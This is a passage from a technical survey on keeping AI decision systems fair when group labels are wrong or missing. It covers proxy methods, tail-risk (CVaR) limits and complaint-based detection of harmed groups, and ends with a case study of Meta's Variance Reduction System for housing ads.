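| 40% | 20.9% (−1.9) | 18.8% (−1.6) | 21.0% (−1.7) | 21.3% (−2.8) |
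| 50% | 21.9% (−3.0) | 21.8% (+0.4) | 21.1% (−1.5) | 21.1% (−1.4) |

Soft assignment usually reduced accuracy less, especially when fewer labels were wrong. But the credit models with a 21% error rate had lost most of their value, because always predicting "no default" would be wrong only about 22% of the time.

The violations are averages over ten random splits of the data. The few positive averages are within one standard error of zero, but individual models varied widely. For soft assignment on the income data with 30% of labels changed, the standard error was 3 points, which implies that results typically varied by about 9 points between splits. An office that deploys one model could therefore exceed its limit by a wide margin.

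The label errors in these tests were random, whereas BISG's errors vary with income and neighbourhood. Both methods allow for non-random errors in theory, but the tests do not show how well they handle them in practice. Soft assignment also needs a labelled sample that resembles the population the system will serve, and Wang and colleagues left the effect of a mismatch to future work.

### Proxies built for the decision

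A proxy can be useful without identifying individuals accurately. In a test on the same income data, Gupta and colleagues used sex as a proxy for race, making a classifier's predicted share of high earners match the actual share for each sex. This reduced the average mismatch across racial groups from 3.7 percentage points to 2.2, almost as much as using race itself did. But the proxy barely helped when the aim was to identify high earners equally well in every racial group.

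*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) sets a standard for a proxy that someone with true labels trains for a developer who has none. For every model the developer might choose, the average calculated with the proxy must be within a margin α of the true group's average. The proxy can be wrong about individuals if those errors cancel out in the averages.

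Suppose half of a neighbourhood's 100 claimants belong to a listed group, and the system checks the 25 people with incomplete forms, 20 of whom are members. Each person checked loses 50 days, so members lose an average of 20 days. A proxy based only on neighbourhood would give everyone a 0.5 probability of membership and estimate the members' average loss at 12.5 days. A better proxy would give people with incomplete forms a probability of 0.8 and everyone else 0.4. It would still misidentify many individuals, but its estimate would be the correct 20 days.

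For parity constraints, Diana and colleagues show that using such a proxy loosens the permitted gap by at most 2α. A harm limit involves only one group's average, so that average can exceed the limit by at most α. The proxy must account for every feature the system can act on, which is harder for a flexible model than for a simple one. Even then, the proxy can fail if group members are harmed more than non-members with identical records, for example because members take longer to find documents.

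### Correcting the group averages

Zhu and colleagues leave weak proxies as they are and correct the averages calculated from them. Suppose labelled people lose 10 days on average and everyone else loses 4. As before, true members make up 80% of the labelled group and 5% of everyone else. If label errors are unrelated to harm, and members lose a days on average while non-members lose b, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 10

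0.05a + 0.95b = 4

The solution is a = 11.6 and b = 3.6, so the true members' average exceeds the 10-day limit. In the original labelling example, however, both estimated groups average 10 days, and the equations give a = 10 instead of 19.2. The equations fail here because the missed members lose far more than the correctly labelled ones.

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm can allow for this by estimating separate error rates for each decision. The office would calculate one set for claimants it checked and another for everyone else. The algorithm compares three proxies, and their errors must then be independent among people with the same true group and decision.

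Corrected averages are risky as training targets. Solving the two equations above gives

a ≈ 1.27 × (labelled average) − 0.27 × (everyone else's average)

so a system could lower the corrected figure by harming more people outside the labelled group. An office could use the figure in an audit, but if it used it in training, it would also need to limit harm to everyone else.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

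Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, extended the bounds to the accuracy of predictions for overlapping groups. Their standard, multicalibration, requires predicted probabilities to match actual frequencies in every group. If a proxy misclassifies a share e of the population, the error for the true group is at most the error measured for the proxy group plus

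min(e, √(MSE × e))

where MSE is the model's mean squared error. An accurate model therefore gets a tighter guarantee even from the same proxy. In a test on 127,118 chest X-rays, recalibrating a model for the proxy groups reduced its guaranteed maximum error for the true groups from about 0.42 to 0.13.

These errors are weighted by group size, so the guarantee is weak for small groups. In a separate test on income data, the proxy for Black women misclassified 2.7% of the population. In a group making up 3% of the population, an error that large would leave the average member with almost no protection.

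*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) applies robust training to how accurately a model ranks cases. It uses CLIP, a model that links images with text, to estimate how many group labels are wrong, without replacing any of them. Training on CLIP's own labels instead would not guarantee fairness for the true groups.

### From classifiers to reinforcement learning

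Wang and colleagues' bound also applies to a fixed policy that makes a sequence of decisions, provided that group membership is fixed at the start. The proof then uses each person's expected total harm. But repeated decisions can widen the range of harm. If the system can check the same claimant four times a year, that person can lose 200 days. Lowering the limit can then guarantee an average loss of at most 10 days a year only if the labels miss at most 5% of members.

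If group membership can change, the policy also affects the label error rate. A new policy might put more people into situations where the labels are unreliable, and the error rate measured under the old policy would then be too low.

Recent work on reinforcement learning addresses parts of the problem. Eaton and colleagues take the group membership functions as given. Choi and colleagues allow a pretrained classifier to supply demographic labels for their reward models, so any classifier errors carry over into the groups their constraints protect.

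*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* deals with uncertainty about how actions change people's situations. Its algorithm compares an optimistic estimate of one group's reward with a pessimistic estimate of the other's, and keeps only policies whose gap is acceptable even in this worst case. If no policy qualifies, it uses one already known to be fair while it gathers more data. More experience reduces uncertainty about the effects of actions, but not about who belongs to a group. A benefits office would have to collect more true group labels to learn that.

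*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) corrects for errors in the reward when training language models. It estimates how often a checker wrongly accepts or rejects an answer and uses those rates to adjust the training signal, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics tasks. The correction resembles Zhu and colleagues' but applies to rewards instead of group membership.

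The closest experiment on group labels is by Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. They trained a language model to predict which film a user would watch next, and judged each answer against past rewards for users with similar preferences. They then replaced some of the preference-group labels with random ones:

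| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| 25% | 75.2% | 11.7 points |
| 50% | 74.3% | 12.0 points |
| 75% | 73.9% | 18.7 points |
| 100% | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| Standard method, without group labels | 71.9% | 12.5 points |

The method tolerated much random error, but with 75% of the labels replaced, the gap was much wider than under the standard method. Overall accuracy was still higher, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. The experiment did not include harm limits or errors that the model could exploit.

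None of these works trains a policy to keep harm to true groups below a cap when their labels are wrong. One way would be to change the Lagrangian method so that each multiplier responds to the highest average harm consistent with the known label errors, instead of the measured average. The office would also need to collect new true labels as the policy changed, because the old error rates might no longer apply.

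## Protecting groups without any membership labels

A cap on the tail average protects groups without using labels or proxies for them, unlike the methods for coping with wrong labels. The tail average, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average harm among the worst-affected fraction α of the population. If the worst-affected tenth of claimants lose at most 10 days on average, then every group that makes up at least a tenth of claimants also loses at most 10 days on average, including groups that nobody has thought to list.

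### Why the tail covers every large group

Suppose the population has n people, the tail average for the fraction α is at most d, and group g has at least αn members. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take the αn members of g who suffer most. Their average is at least as high as the whole group's, because the members left out suffer no more than those kept.
2. The αn worst-affected people in the population suffer at least as much in total as any other αn people, including those members of g.
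3. The average for g is therefore at most the tail average, which is at most d.

In the four-cell example, suppose each claimant's expected loss equals the average for their cell, so it is 16 days for half the population and 4 days for the other half. The system meets all four single-attribute limits, but its tail average is 16 days for any α up to one half, so it breaks a 10-day tail limit. An auditor can detect this breach without knowing anyone's sex or age.

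Software does not have to sort the population to find the tail. An equivalent formula uses a threshold η:

tail average = the minimum over η of [η + (1/α) × the average of max(0, h_i − η)]

For the worst-affected quarter of this population, a threshold of 10 gives 10 + 4 × 3 = 22, and a threshold of 16 gives the minimum, 16. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) adds this threshold to the Lagrangian method. The combined method trains the policy with the multiplier and threshold fixed, then collects new data and updates both.

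With a multiplier λ on the tail limit, one more unit of harm to a person above the threshold adds λ/(αn) to the penalty, and harm to anyone below it adds nothing. The penalty depends on how much harm a person suffers, so a wrong group label cannot lower it.

This protection sharply limits the office's choice of whom to check. Like a 10-day limit for every person, a 10-day tail limit would allow all 200 checks only if the office chose claimants by plain lottery. A 20-day tail limit on the worst-affected tenth would let the office make 40 checks among the 100 claimants it most wants to check and spread the other 160 evenly over everyone else.

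Groups smaller than α get a weaker guarantee. If harm is never negative, a group with a smaller share p can have an average harm of up to dα/p. With a 10-day limit on the worst-affected tenth, a group of 20 people could average 50 days, so the system could check all of them. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that small groups are still protected in combination. Two groups of 60 claimants are each too small for the full guarantee, but together they can average no more than 10 days.

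### Bad luck and high risk

The main objection to a tail limit is that it can treat bad luck as unfairness. Suppose a lottery picks 100 of the 1,000 claimants, and each of them loses 100 days. Everyone runs the same 10% risk, so no group bears more risk than any other. Yet the worst-affected tenth lose 100 days each, ten times the limit. One round of results would look the same if the system had deliberately targeted those 100 people:

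| | Lottery | Targeting the same 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | 10 days | 10 days |
| Tail average of actual losses, worst tenth | 100 days | 100 days |
| Tail average of expected losses, worst tenth | 10 days | 100 days |

A 10-day tail limit on actual losses would also stop most ordinary checks. Under that limit, the worst-affected tenth could lose at most 1,000 days in total, which allows only 20 checks of 50 days each.

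The reply, in the last row of the table, is to cap predicted risk instead of outcomes. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) take the tail average of each person's expected loss given their recorded features. This covers every sufficiently large group that those features can define, but not a group of people who merely had bad luck. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) draws the same distinction for the effects of a policy change. The tail average of predicted effects is milder than that of actual effects, because it leaves out subpopulations that differ only in ways the features do not show.

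Predicted risk is harder to measure than actual loss. The benefits system usually has data from only one encounter with each claimant, so it has to use data on similar people to estimate how long a check would leave someone without payment. Duchi and colleagues assume that risk changes gradually as features change. Their method reduces to ordinary averaging if the assumed rate of change is zero, and to the tail of actual losses if it is unlimited.

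The method's theoretical guarantee requires a lot of data. With ten features, halving the error bound takes about 2,000 times as many examples. In simulations with one to ten features, however, the method clearly beat the alternatives with as few as 500 examples.

The features must also capture whatever makes one group's risk higher. Suppose the records show only each claimant's neighbourhood, and half the claimants in every neighbourhood are disabled. Disabled claimants lose 18 days on average and the others lose 2. The predicted loss is 10 days for everyone, so the system appears to meet a 10-day tail limit. Duchi and colleagues allow for such hidden traits with δ, the most that knowing the trait could change anyone's predicted harm. A large group's average can then exceed the tail average by at most δ, which is 8 days here, but an office that has never recorded disability can only guess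 at δ.

Whether a method used outcomes or predictions made a large difference in a test on the COMPAS data. Duchi and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, then divided the test data into two groups in seven different ways, such as Black and non-Black defendants. For each split, they recorded the error for the group with the higher error. Ordinary training gave errors of about 38% on six splits and 45% on the seventh. Compared with ordinary training, methods that focused on the largest actual losses raised the error on every split, by between 1 and 11 percentage points. The better version of the predicted-risk method lowered the error by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six splits and barely changed it on the seventh, which compared young and older defendants. The gains were small, but the training did not use the splits to define groups.

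A cap on actual losses is still useful against severe harm, which is bad even when it falls at random. In the earlier example of the over-65s, 20 ordinary checks and five long investigations each produced an average loss of 10 days. The worst-affected tenth of the group would lose 50 days each from the checks and an average of 100 from the investigations. A separate 60-day limit on this tenth's average loss would allow the checks but forbid the investigations. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) takes a similar approach in a test on nursery applications, controlling the worst losses separately for families in better and worse financial circumstances.

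### Two early methods

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) addresses how a system that minimises average error can begin fair and become unfair. For example, if a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it. The next version then trains on fewer of their recordings and works even worse for them.

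They simulated this with two groups that each gained 1,000 new users per round. Ordinary training was accurate for both at first, but small random differences grew, and after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared from the data. Their alternative ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it, so it is similar to the tail average but stricter. This method kept accuracy for the minority group at about 80%. They also proved that if the worst-case loss stays low enough in each round, no group's share of users falls below the minimum the guarantee requires.

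For a test with real people, the researchers trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They used five mixtures of the two dialects and two training methods, which produced ten systems. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, rated it from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user population would change. For African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 under ordinary training to 4.0 under the other method, and the share of users who would stay rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

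The workers copied tweets in an assigned dialect, not necessarily their own, and nobody observed them leaving a real service. Hashimoto and colleagues also called their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the largest losses may not belong to the groups that have historically suffered discrimination. The method can concentrate on a group that does well on average but has a few members with very large losses. It is also vulnerable to bad data, since a cluster of corrupted records can look like a badly served minority.

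*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method designed to avoid focusing on such outliers. It alternates between training two models, a learner that makes predictions and an adversary that identifies kinds of people, described by their features and outcomes, for whom the learner makes many mistakes. The adversary gives those people more weight in the learner's next round of training. In the paper's tests, the adversary was a simple linear model, so it could pick out broad regions of error but not scattered individual mistakes.

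They removed race and sex from three datasets and used them only to score the results. The score, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the score for the worst-served group, and the share of people whose race a simple model could predict from the remaining data:

| Data | Ordinary training | Hashimoto and colleagues | Lahoti and colleagues | Race predicted correctly |
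|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 90% |
| Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 94% |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 61% |

On the income data, the adversary did slightly better than a method that used everyone's group label and gave small groups more weight. On the COMPAS data, it did not help the worst-served group. Lahoti and colleagues suggest two reasons: the features predict group membership less well there, and many of the recorded outcomes are wrong. The last column only roughly supports the first reason, because a model can predict race accurately by always guessing the majority.

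The method therefore needs no membership labels, but it relies on the same correlations that let a lender's model infer race from an address. If nothing in the data distinguishes a harmed group from everyone else, the adversary cannot find it. A team with no demographic data also cannot check whether the training helped.

### Unknown groups and tails since 2025

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains a model to divide people into groups, along with a separate classifier for each group. It proves a limit on how far the result can fall short of what true labels would have achieved, which depends on how much the learned groups differ from the real ones. This limit has the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' similar bound for wrong labels, because measuring that difference requires true labels.

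The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) finds mixed evidence on whether helping the worst-off also narrows gaps between demographic groups. That is a problem for parity constraints but not for harm limits, which cap each group's harm regardless of the gaps. The survey describes worst-case methods as especially promising for intersectional subgroups, which a designer may not have thought to define.

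In reinforcement learning, researchers usually measure the tail over episodes instead of people. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to navigate around hazards. Each robot had a budget of 25 units of harm per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, average harm was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. One algorithm averaged 19 units across all episodes, within the budget, but 139 units in its worst tenth.

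Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints in 38 training runs, some of which targeted the tail directly. As the penalties increased, the robots almost stopped earning reward, yet tail harm stayed far above the budget. Results were much better on tasks where simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. A method that penalises predicted tail harm met the tail limit in every run on three of these four tasks, but on none of the four navigation tasks. They suggest that a system can control tail harm only if it can regularly produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They did not establish this as the cause, because every success came from one type of task.

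By analogy, a benefits office could meet a strict tail limit at little expense if it could check claims before payments were due. If every profitable check delayed payment by 50 days, the office would have to make fewer checks or spread them more evenly to meet the limit.

The limit's effect also depends on how an episode is defined. If each episode is one claimant's case, the worst tenth of episodes are the worst-affected tenth of claimants, and the lottery objection applies. If an episode is a whole round of claims, the limit protects against unusually bad rounds. The same people could then lose 50 days in every round without any round being worse than another.

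Tail limits also become harder to check as a system improves and violations become rarer. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) show that estimates of CVaR constraints become unreliable when violations are rare. They propose a more stable estimator for a related limit on the probability that total harm exceeds a threshold.

### Finding harmed groups from errors

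A tail limit can restrict harm to a group without revealing which group it is. To find out, an office can take the people with sound claims whom the system checked by mistake and cluster them into sets with similar records. It then compares each set's average loss with the average for everyone else.

Suppose 80 of the 1,000 claimants have documents in two different surnames, and the system checks 48 of them. The 80 lose 30 days on average, while the other 920 lose about 8. Clustering could reveal this pattern even if nobody had thought of surnames as a source of harm. The office should confirm the finding on new claims before it decides whether to list the group, as it should for any group found by searching.

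Clustering the system's errors relies only on what the office records, so it will not reveal a kind of harm that goes unrecorded, such as a humiliating interview. People who experienced the harm can report it themselves.

### Finding harmed groups from complaints

One complaint rarely shows whether a person was unlucky or belongs to a group that the system treats badly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that complaints must be analysed together to answer this, and finds that many reporting systems are not designed to do so. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, provide a statistical test:

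1. List the groups to monitor and find each one's share of the people who use the system.
2. Record which groups each person who complains belongs to.
3. After every complaint, raise the score of each group the person belongs to and lower the others.
4. Flag a group when its score shows that its share of complaints is more than β times its share of the population.

One version of the score works like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with £1 and, at each complaint, bets that the group is over-represented. If it isn't, the chance of ever reaching £290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups and a threshold of £290, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long the test runs and even if the office checks the scores after every complaint.

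The test needs much less personal data than a harm limit does. Only people who complain have to disclose their membership, and the population shares can come from a census. But somebody must list the groups beforehand, so the test can't detect a group that nobody has described.

Dai and colleagues first applied the test to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They monitored 29 groups defined by age and sex. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, which corresponds to dates from 22 February to 20 April 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, so the results show how quickly reports could have identified the group, but not how quickly anyone would have noticed the side effect.

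Their second test used 183,000 rejected mortgage applications from 2019 and 115 combinations of race, sex and age. The harm was being rejected despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No real complaints existed, so they simulated three patterns: applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain, everyone complained, or applicants with weaker finances were more likely to complain.

With β set at 1.2, the gambling version flagged its first group after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on the pattern. The flagged groups actually suffered this harm at 1.65 to 1.70 times the average rate. Raising β to 1.8 increased the wait to between about 4,600 and 16,400 complaints. A faster but less rigorous version was more easily skewed. In one setting where applicants with weaker finances complained most, the first group it flagged had, on average, only 1.05 times the usual risk.

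### Who fails to complain

Complaints reflect both how often people suffer harm and how often they report it. Dai and colleagues' analysis implies that

share of complaints / share of population = relative risk × relative reporting rate

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the population's. The relative reporting rate is the group's complaints per harmful event divided by the population's.

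Suppose people over 65 make up 10% of claimants and suffer wrongful delays at twice the average rate. If they are half as likely as the average claimant to report a given delay, they will also make up 10% of complaints, and the test will probably never flag them. The test can also flag a group that is not at higher risk but reports harm unusually often. A designer can guard against these false alarms by assuming an upper limit on over-reporting, though this does not help detect groups that under-report. For example, if no group reports harm more than 1.25 times as often as average, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of complaints must have at least 1.4 times the average risk.

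The problem that harms people can also keep them from reporting the harm. For example, claimants who cannot read the office's English letters may miss a request for documents and lose payments, and they may also miss the part of those letters that explains how to complain. Small groups are at a further disadvantage, because when two groups face the same relative risk and report harm at the same rate, the test tends to flag the larger one first.

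An office can estimate reporting rates by asking a random sample of claimants whether they lost payments and whether they complained. If the survey showed that older claimants reported their delays at half the average rate, the office could divide their complaint ratio of 1 by 0.5 to recover the true relative risk of 2. The sample must include people who have stopped claiming, and the interviewers must speak the languages missing from the letters.

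## Meta's housing advertisements: a learned system bound by estimated race

In January 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began using a learning system that had to meet targets for sex and estimated race when choosing who saw housing advertisements in the United States. The system resulted from a lawsuit, so its targets and many of its results are public, and outside researchers have tested it with real advertisements. This case offers a rare chance to see how a constraint on estimated groups works on real people.

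### The lawsuit and the settlement

Nearly six years before the settlement, ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and others from seeing their ads. The Department of Housing and Urban Development charged the company with discrimination in March 2019. The company settled a separate suit by the National Fair Housing Alliance that month, and by December it had restricted the options housing advertisers could use to choose an audience.

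Even when advertisers' targeting was restricted, Meta's software still chose which people in their audience saw an ad. An audience may contain a million people when the budget will reach only a few thousand. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups, even if advertisers cannot target by sex, age or ZIP code.

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, in its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged disparate treatment and disparate impact, and said that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same day. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and gave up a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to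 build what became the Variance Reduction System, which would make the group of people who saw each housing ad more similar to the group who could have seen it.

The lawsuit alleged discrimination based on seven characteristics: race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. The new system had to cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, so it had no target for disabled renters or families with children.

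### What the targets measure

An impression is one display of an ad to one person. For each ad, Meta compares two sets of shares. The delivered share of a group is the fraction of the ad's impressions that went to its members. The eligible share is the group's fraction of the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and saw at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. People who saw more ads count for more. The settlement's measure of the gap, which it calls variance, is

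variance = ½ × Σ_g |eligible share of g − delivered share of g|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 60% of the impressions go to men, the variance is 10%, the share of impressions that would have to move from men to women to close the gap. For race, the sum runs over four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

The targets say what percentage of housing ads must have a variance of no more than 10% or 5%. They started lower and rose to their final level at the end of 2023. In the first reporting period, 82.6% of the ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to be within 10% for sex and 72.2% for estimated race, and Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, confirmed results of 89.7% and 77.2%. The table gives the final targets, with the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

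| | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

These are parity targets, not caps on harm. They limit how far each group's share of the impressions can differ from its share of the eligible audience, but not how many members of a group never see an ad. They also take the advertiser's audience as given. If an advertiser targets a mostly white region, the eligible audience is mostly white, and the system keeps the audience that sees the ad mostly white too. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, the Meta engineers who described the system, defend this baseline on the grounds that Meta's rules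 already restrict targeting and its ranking software does not influence who is eligible.

The measure gives small groups little protection. If Black users make up 10% of an ad's eligible audience, Meta could show the ad to none of them and the variance could still be 10%, which is within the looser threshold. Weighting a subgroup's gap by its size causes the same problem.

No target covers race and sex together. With an evenly divided audience, Meta could therefore show an ad only to Black men and white women, and both variances would be zero. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. An ad with a variance within 10% for sex may also exceed 10% for race. If 91.7% of ads are within 10% for sex and 81.0% are for race, as few as 72.7% could be within 10% for both.

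The calculation for sex leaves out impressions to people whose gender Meta does not know, so Meta could stop showing housing ads to all of them without changing that figure.

### How the system works

Meta chooses each ad by auction. When a space opens on someone's screen, the ads aimed at that person compete, and the highest total bid wins:

total bid = advertiser's bid × adjustment factor + quality score

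The factor is normally 1. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the system changes it for housing ads:

1. Meta collects the surnames and ZIP codes of people who have seen an ad until it has a batch of a set size. It estimates the batch's racial make-up with BISG, adds random noise, and adds the result to the ad's running totals. The noise hides any one person's contribution. Counts by sex come from users' profiles and also receive noise.
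2. One controller for sex and another for race each receive a numerical summary of the next potential viewer. They also learn which groups have so far received more or less than their eligible share.
3. Each controller votes either to raise the bid or to leave it alone. The system raises the bid only if both vote to do so.
4. The auction runs with the new bid, and Meta updates the totals after the next batch.

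The summary comes from a model that predicts which ads people click, and Meta excludes features that directly contain or derive from sex or race. But the controllers can work only by learning which summaries are common in which groups. In training, a controller gains a point for each impression that goes to an under-served group and loses one for each that goes to an over-served group. It receives only the noisy total for each batch. If seven of ten impressions went to the under-served group and three to the over-served group, the total before noise is 4, and the controller must infer from many batches which kinds of viewer earned the points.

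This differs from the Lagrangian method, in which the penalty grows as long as a group exceeds its limit. Each controller receives only the direction of the gap, and the adjustment has a fixed size, so an ad with a variance of 2% gets the same adjustment as one with 30%. Meta set the upward factor so that it would lift a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. The method does not guarantee that ads will meet their targets, so Meta has to check afterwards whether enough have.

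In a second version, whenever the system would otherwise have left the bid unchanged, it lowers the bid enough to put the ad last about 85% of the time. This version can disadvantage people who belong to one under-served group and one over-served group. Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too many Black users. For a Black woman, the sex controller would raise the bid but the race controller would not, so the system lowers it, as it would for a Black man.

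Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in a simulation and in a two-week trial on Meta's live system. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10%:

| | Simulation: sex | Simulation: race | Live: sex | Live: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise bids only | 84% | 51% | 54% | 30% |
| Raise and lower bids | 92% | 68% | 76% | 54% |

For example, a 54% reduction would take the share of such ads from 40% to about 18%. The paper attributes the weaker live results to the demands of running the system at scale and to a simulator that did not fully match real auctions. The improvement may have been smaller for race than for sex because race has four groups or because its labels are estimated.

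### An outside test

Imana and colleagues ran the first fully independent test. They bought each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two education programmes, insurance and a financial product. Each was run on three audiences for sex and three for race, which made 36 pairs. Every ad had a one-day budget of $20 and an audience list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, split evenly among Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

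Without the system, race variance was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Sex variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct.

The race results are more encouraging than the errors in BISG might suggest. Imana and colleagues took race from voter records, not from BISG, and in their tests a system trained on estimated race also reduced the gap between groups defined by the race voters had reported. Measuring with BISG labels can understate the variance. Suppose the labels identify 60% of Black users correctly and wrongly label 10% of white users as Black. If delivery depends on people's true race and not on the labels, the measured variance will be half the true variance, so an ad measured at 10% will really be at 20%.

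However, they had to estimate Meta's baseline, which they did by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on. If all of those ads had reached too few Black users, the average would also have been too low, and the variances would have looked small. A large error of this kind is unlikely because Black users received about 42% of the impressions and made up about 43% of the accounts that Meta matched to the lists. But Meta's true baseline also depends on how active people are.

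Race was also tied to location. Meta does not report the race of an ad's viewers, so Imana and colleagues drew Black voters from some media markets and white voters from others, then inferred race from where the impressions went. A change in delivery by location would look like a change by race. Earlier studies checked for this by swapping which markets each group came from and found similar results, but Imana and colleagues skipped the swap to save money.

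With the system on, ads also reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. These are largely the same finding, since reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 10.9%. Competition from other advertisers could account for some of the difference, because the two copies of an ad ran on different audiences to avoid bidding against each other.

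None of the ads was for housing, because Meta requires housing ads to carry the label and the researchers could not have run one without it. The audiences came from one state and contained only Black and white users, so the tests provide little evidence about Hispanic users or large national campaigns.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States. Austin (2023), Meta's vice president for civil rights, announced the extension that October in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. Imana and colleagues found that the system had a much weaker effect on ads with these labels than on housing ads. They ran the hair-product ad on three audiences under each label. Black users received 60–65% of the impressions without the system, 55–60% when the ad carried a job or credit label, and 43–44% when it carried the housing label. One ad is weak evidence, but the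 difference is consistent with Meta's incentives, because the settlement's targets bind Meta only for housing.

### Levelling down

The settlement's targets do not rule out levelling down. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for an ad, and each person who sees it does so once:

| | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 360 | 240 | 10% |
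| Impressions move from men to women | 300 | 300 | 0% |
| Men lose, women gain nothing | 240 | 240 | 0% |
| Both lose | 200 | 200 | 0% |

The last three outcomes score equally well on the settlement's measure. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also points out that Meta can meet the targets by levelling down.

Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the hair-product ad, which Meta's software shows mainly to Black women when the system is off. They compared Black and white users in three audiences, and women and men in three others. In four of the six comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw the ad with the system on, as in the last row of the table. In a fifth, far fewer people in one group saw it, without a matching increase in the other. This is direct evidence of levelling down, but for a single product and with small budgets.

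Whether levelling down matters depends on what the ad offers. If the ad is for one flat, and everyone who sees it has the same chance of getting it, the chance that a woman gets it rises from 40% with no correction to 50% in any of the other rows. Women gain from levelling down here because they face fewer rivals. This is a reasonable argument for parity, and it resembles the exception Mittelstadt and colleagues allow for competition over scarce goods. But the settlement also covers ads for mortgages, home insurance and appraisals. A lender can usually take on another customer, so a woman who misses a mortgage offer is no better off when more men miss it too.

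A per-group harm limit would distinguish between these outcomes. If the harm is not seeing the ad, and no more than 70% of either group may miss it, at least 300 men and 300 women must see it. Only the second row complies. But the number of people an ad reaches depends on the advertiser's budget, and no system can reach 300 people from each group if the advertiser has paid for 100 impressions. Imana and colleagues suggest the more practical rule that the system must not reduce an ad's total impressions. Meta could check this by running some ads without the system, as it did in its own trial. The rule would exclude the last two rows, but it would still let the system show an ad repeatedly to the same people.

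They also tested a simpler way to balance an audience, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. Compared with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system, the split campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person in the great majority of 36 comparisons. The losses therefore came from Meta's design and not from balancing itself. Splitting the budget also sets money aside for each intersectional subgroup, which Meta's system does not do. But it requires a label for everyone in the audience, the number of campaigns multiplies with each added attribute, and equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions.

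### What the terms allowed

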